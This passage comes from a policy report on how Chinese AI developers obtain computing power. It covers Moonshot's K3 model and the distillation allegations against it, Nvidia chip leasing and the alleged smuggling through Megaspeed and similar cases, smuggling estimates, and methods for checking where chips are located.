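More efficient methods also explain some of the progress. The study of financial markets' reactions reports that technical commentators credited the low cost of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, to its architecture, heavy use of reinforcement learning and engineering under US chip controls. Moonshot says K3's new design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability.

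But by the estimates in the table, K3's main run also used four to eight times as many operations as K2's, so Moonshot still needed more computing power despite its better methods. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters that a new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, could halve training costs. In an article, Li Yutong calls it "Moon Clip", apparently meaning the MuonClip optimizer that Moonshot had already used for K2. If so, it cannot explain K3's advantage over K2.

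The remaining explanation is copying from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" to do this on a large scale and switched between ways of reaching the American models to avoid detection. He gave no evidence that Fable 5's answers had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US authorities had found American models' watermarks in many Chinese ones, according to Fang (2026) in *白宮指控月之暗面竊取美AI模型 疑經泰國繞道購輝達晶片* ("White House accuses Moonshot of stealing US AI models"). Such traces alone would not prove deliberate copying, because text written by American models is all over the public internet.

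The day before Kratsios's post, Huang denied that K3 was a distilled model. After the post, Moonshot employee Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That is much too short for K3's main training run, but it might be long enough for a last round of training on Fable's answers. The dates also do not rule out copying from older American models.

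Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, criticized K3's release but said that distillation could not explain its performance. Since he had no interest in defending Moonshot, his statement is better evidence than the company's own denial. Distillation can make the later stages of training cheaper, but a developer needs a strong model first. Even if Moonshot used distillation, it still had to do a main training run several times the size of K2's.

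### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The Thai operator's records could settle where Moonshot trained K3. They would need to show a large job running continuously during the months of K3's main run and, ideally, a transfer to China of a file the size of the finished model. Proof that Moonshot had an account would not be enough, since it could have used the chips for experiments or to serve customers.

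Anthropic's account records could be used to test the copying claim, because they would show how many answers Moonshot collected and when. Outside researchers can check the claimed efficiency gain by training small models with K2's and K3's designs on the same data and comparing the results.

Financial filings can help show how much of a company's computing went into experiments. Epoch AI has compared the disclosed compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of their final training runs. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong, which would require it to publish accounts. If those accounts separated foreign rentals from chips in China, they would show how much Moonshot relied on each.

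The November 2026 rule may provide a further test. If renting mattered a great deal, companies that lose large foreign leases in February 2027 should fall behind Chinese rivals that train mainly on chips at home. The comparison will be clearest for models that start training after the deadline. It will be harder to interpret if the companies that lost their leases also receive most of the licensed H200s.

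## Whether legal leasing also fed smuggling

Megaspeed, which rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, is under criminal investigation over possible smuggling. But no public case includes proof that an operator took chips out of a working lease and sent them to China.

Leasing could have given smugglers cover. A cloud operator has ordinary reasons to order thousands of chips it will not use itself, keep its customers' names private, and move hardware between warehouses and data centers. A smuggler who claims to run a cloud business can do the same things without attracting much attention.

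Leasing could also have reduced the need to smuggle. Smuggled chips sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so a company that can rent legally has less reason to buy them. Leasing could have lowered demand for smuggled chips while also making them easier to obtain.

A real lease also makes diverting chips to China harder, because a tenant that has paid for 2,000 servers will notice if they are missing. Unless the tenant itself wants the chips in China, an operator can divert only those it has ordered beyond what its tenants use.

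### Megaspeed's missing chips

Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded Megaspeed in 2023 and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware traces Megaspeed to 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state.

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited them in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (no relation to Alice Huang), said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the warehouses.

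Some of the missing chips may have only just arrived. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). That is about a third of the 50,000, and new hardware can spend weeks in a warehouse before anyone installs it.

These chips also look like the hardware for one of Alibaba's leases. In July 2025, Megaspeed ordered 249 GB300 racks, which matched the capacity in an Alibaba agreement. That order would come to 17,928 chips at about $44,800 each, close to the price of about $44,900 per chip in the November import records. If the imported chips came from that order, Megaspeed probably bought them for Alibaba's lease and not for resale in China.

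Nvidia may also have checked the data centers against an incomplete list. Bloomberg found that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. An auditor who expected 86,000 chips and found 86,000 would have reported nothing missing. That could explain why Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be. But Bloomberg's finding does not show that the chips missing from the list were the ones missing from the data centers.

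Other evidence casts doubt on Nvidia's account. According to Stanciuc, Nvidia told US officials that it had visited the two data center operators that denied having Megaspeed's servers, but it would not comment on them. Nvidia also says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet the GB300 order and the imports came later. The order and imports may have gone through a server maker, but in that case the ban did not control sales by the companies Nvidia supplies.

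An October 2025 letter from the office of Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cites a report that US officials found restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. Chips could be left in boxes because the building is unfinished or because they are going to be shipped to China. At Megaspeed's average import price, 50,000 chips would cost about $1.7 billion, so leaving them idle for long would be expensive for a rental business.

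Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024 and that Justice now led a criminal inquiry, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

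Two people who know Alice Huang make a broader allegation in The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia*. They say she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald reports that these involved about 240,000 banned chips and went through Chinese companies. Even if all 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's rental business were among them, the other 190,000 or so would have reached China some other way.

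Megaspeed became a political issue when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia exports to Megaspeed. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23 (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*), but the remote-access rule remained in force.

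### Alibaba's loan and the headquarters test

Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) traces the financing through the companies' units in Singapore and Malaysia. Grunewald says the arrangement makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

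The loan alone would not have made Megaspeed's purchases illegal, because a lender does not count as a parent company under the headquarters test. But if Megaspeed had defaulted and Alibaba had taken over the Malaysian business, the chips would have belonged to a company with a Chinese parent. BIS could have treated the takeover as an in-country transfer that needed a license.

The loan strengthens the argument that Megaspeed bought the chips "for" Alibaba. Alibaba was a lender and a major customer, and it paid deposits that roughly covered the cost of the hardware. An independent cloud company normally takes the risk that its chips will sit idle or lose value, but Alibaba seems to have taken on much of that risk.

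Alibaba's relationship with Alice Huang may also have begun as a way around the controls. According to The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*, three people with direct knowledge said Nvidia's sales team introduced them months before the October 2022 controls. The introduction itself would not have broken any chip rule, since Alibaba could still buy the chips directly.

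Megaspeed's head office may be a bigger legal problem than the loan. Grunewald reports that New York Times reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the company's directors were based in China. Cotton's letter says the chief executive, a Singaporean, lived in Shanghai. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the nonprofit research group C4ADS, describes a network of owners who may have ties to China.

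If Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China, suppliers needed a license for every advanced chip they sold it after the headquarters test took effect in November 2023. Sales without a license would have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia and served a paying tenant. Investigators could therefore find a serious export violation at Megaspeed without finding any smuggling into China.

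### Other smuggling cases

The other known cases differ in whether anyone was actually renting out the chips.

| Case | Alleged, missing or reported chips | Was there a rental business? | Response or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | Yes, in Southeast Asia | Denies smuggling. Nvidia says it found substantially all |
| Super Micro and OBON | About 80,000 | Alleged resale through brokers | Prosecution began in March 2026 |
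| Aperia | About 10,000 | Yes, a cloud provider in Singapore | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Shanghai data center | At least one 72-chip rack, plus other servers | Filings show loans, not foreign leases | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Moonshot in Qingyang | 256, at eight per server | Yes, but inside China | Moonshot disputes the filings |
| Tampa front company | Hundreds | No, alleged resale | Charges announced in November 2025 |

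US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and others with sending servers to China through a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1". Grunewald reports that a Bangkok company called OBON received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

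OBON would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run the servers, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. According to the indictment, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying. The alleged scheme was resale through Company-1, though Epoch AI discusses the case as an example of diversion by cloud companies.

The case still gives some support to the idea that leasing helped smugglers hide. By 2025, little-known companies in Southeast Asia were placing billion-dollar orders to serve real tenants, so a similar order from a smuggler would have looked less strange. But a supplier could have checked whether the buyer had enough electricity to run the chips, which would have exposed the problem without banning any leases.

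Aperia, a Singapore company, had an actual cloud business and was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region. Prosecutors accuse its chief executive of running a smuggling operation. An official partnership made a company look like a legitimate buyer, which would have helped a smuggler whether or not the company rented chips to Chinese customers.

The Shanghai case became public on November 27, 2026. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Bloomberg looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built it. Gigabyte would not identify the first buyer. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the same site.

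The Shanghai rack suggests that size is not much of an obstacle to smuggling, although Bloomberg could not establish how the rack reached China. Jensen Huang once said that these systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

The data center has ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, but Shuoyao calls its dealings with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". CFi.CN's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026) ("Nvidia Blackwell chips appear in linked Shanghai data center") reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that Nvidia says all its transactions complied with the law at the time. Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Aivres and Nvidia itself, so a rack built by Gigabyte does not match its known purchases. One rack would account for less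 than 0.2 percent of the 50,000 missing chips.

According to filings reported in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), Moonshot agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers inside China, in the western city of Qingyang. The owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a drone distributor. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcohol and used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a bank loan.

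Moonshot says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin and did not take part in or approve the financing. The records stopped mentioning Moonshot after Bloomberg asked about them. Bloomberg could not determine whether anyone had obtained an export license. Nvidia and Super Micro said they did not do business with the companies involved.

If the filings are accurate, renting the servers to Moonshot gave their owner an income and helped it borrow the money to buy them. This differs from legal leasing abroad because the chips were already in China when Moonshot rented them.

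Many smaller schemes had no connection to renting. The Tampa defendants allegedly used a fake real estate business to send chips through Malaysia to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). Kondi found 50 shipments, together worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to China and Hong Kong. They averaged $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server, so the sender would not have needed to pose as a data center company.

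### What the smuggling estimates include

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. It combines two methods, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

For the first method, Epoch AI listed alleged diversions totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all diversion, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

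The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the known cases put 150,000 H100-equivalents in China, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of about 190,000, while a rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI's estimate from this method was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method follows the older CNAS estimate for 2024 and multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI added data for 2025 and an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, and estimated about 700,000 H100-equivalents. It gave the first method more weight in the combined estimate because indictments contain specific quantities.

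Neither method measures how much smuggling depended on leasing, but Epoch AI's list of cases gives a rough idea. Megaspeed and Aperia, the two rental businesses, account for about 121,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list, or 43 percent, with 111,000 from Megaspeed alone. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were really in warehouses in Southeast Asia, the rental businesses' share would fall to 6 percent.

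OBON accounts for another 141,000. Counting every company that could pass as a cloud provider would therefore link 93 percent of the alleged diversion to the cloud industry. However, there are no documented cases of chips being rented to a tenant before they went to China.

The 1.5-gigawatt estimate from late 2026 is much higher. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* puts the number of chips at up to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 466,000, but it covers only the period through the end of 2025. If the higher figure is right, the known cases make up a smaller share of all smuggling and are a less reliable guide to how most of it worked.

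### Whether leasing replaced smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while Chinese companies were also signing larger leases abroad. So leasing did not replace smuggling outright. But demand for AI computing was rising, and smuggling might have grown even faster if Chinese companies had been unable to rent.

The H20 ban provides some evidence that legal access reduces smuggling. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China from April to July 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 sales. Epoch AI says that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the ban, but it does not know whether demand recovered after China itself restricted H20 imports. The evidence also applies less directly to leasing, because an H20 that a company can install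 in Beijing is a closer substitute for a smuggled chip than a lease in Johor.

The price in the Moonshot filings suggests that foreign leases could not meet every need. Moonshot allegedly agreed to pay about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg puts at roughly 350 percent above the going US rate. A company that could have done the same work in Malaysia would have had little reason to pay that much. Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers in July because K3 was overloading its clusters, so it may have wanted chips in China to serve users there. Leasing abroad probably replaced smuggled chips more easily for training than for serving Chinese users or handling their personal data.

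Moonshot also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which it scrapped after the November rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If Moonshot and similar companies now buy or rent more smuggled chips in China, that would be evidence that leasing had reduced smuggling.

The number of chips smuggled into China after leasing ended would be better evidence than their price. The number should rise if leasing had mainly replaced smuggling and fall if leasing had mainly given smugglers cover. The price should rise in either case, because former renters turned to the black market or because chips became harder to divert. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the leasing limits from the effects of the new country licenses, tougher enforcement and legal H200 sales.

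### What audits and location checks could settle

An audit of Megaspeed could show whether its chips are still in Southeast Asia. Auditors would need a complete list of serial numbers from Nvidia and the server makers, and would have to check every data center and warehouse at about the same time. Otherwise an operator could move servers between sites and show them twice. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so earlier counts may be out of date.

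Nvidia had begun checking more customers before the rule. In July 2026 it shortened its list of authorized customers in Asia, sent out inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). Such checks should catch a company like OBON that has nowhere to run its servers, but they are less likely to catch an operator with a real data center that diverts a fraction of its stock.

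Electricity records would help inspectors check large operators. Running 50,000 Blackwell chips in full racks takes about 83 megawatts, so an operator that claims to be using that many in a data center drawing 20 megawatts would need to explain the difference. But chips boxed in a warehouse use almost no power, so inspectors would still have to open the boxes.

While a chip is switched on, its reply time can also help prove where it is. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A reply within five milliseconds would prove that the chip was within about 500 kilometers of Singapore. A slow reply would prove little, because network delays can also slow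 replies from a chip in Johor.

To find out whether leasing provided cover for smuggling, investigators would also have to compare each chip's location history with the operator's leases. A chip that had served a tenant in Johor before reaching Shanghai would be the first clear example of diversion from a working lease. If a chip had gone from a warehouse to China without ever running, the rental business might have helped the operator obtain it, but no tenant would have lost computing power.
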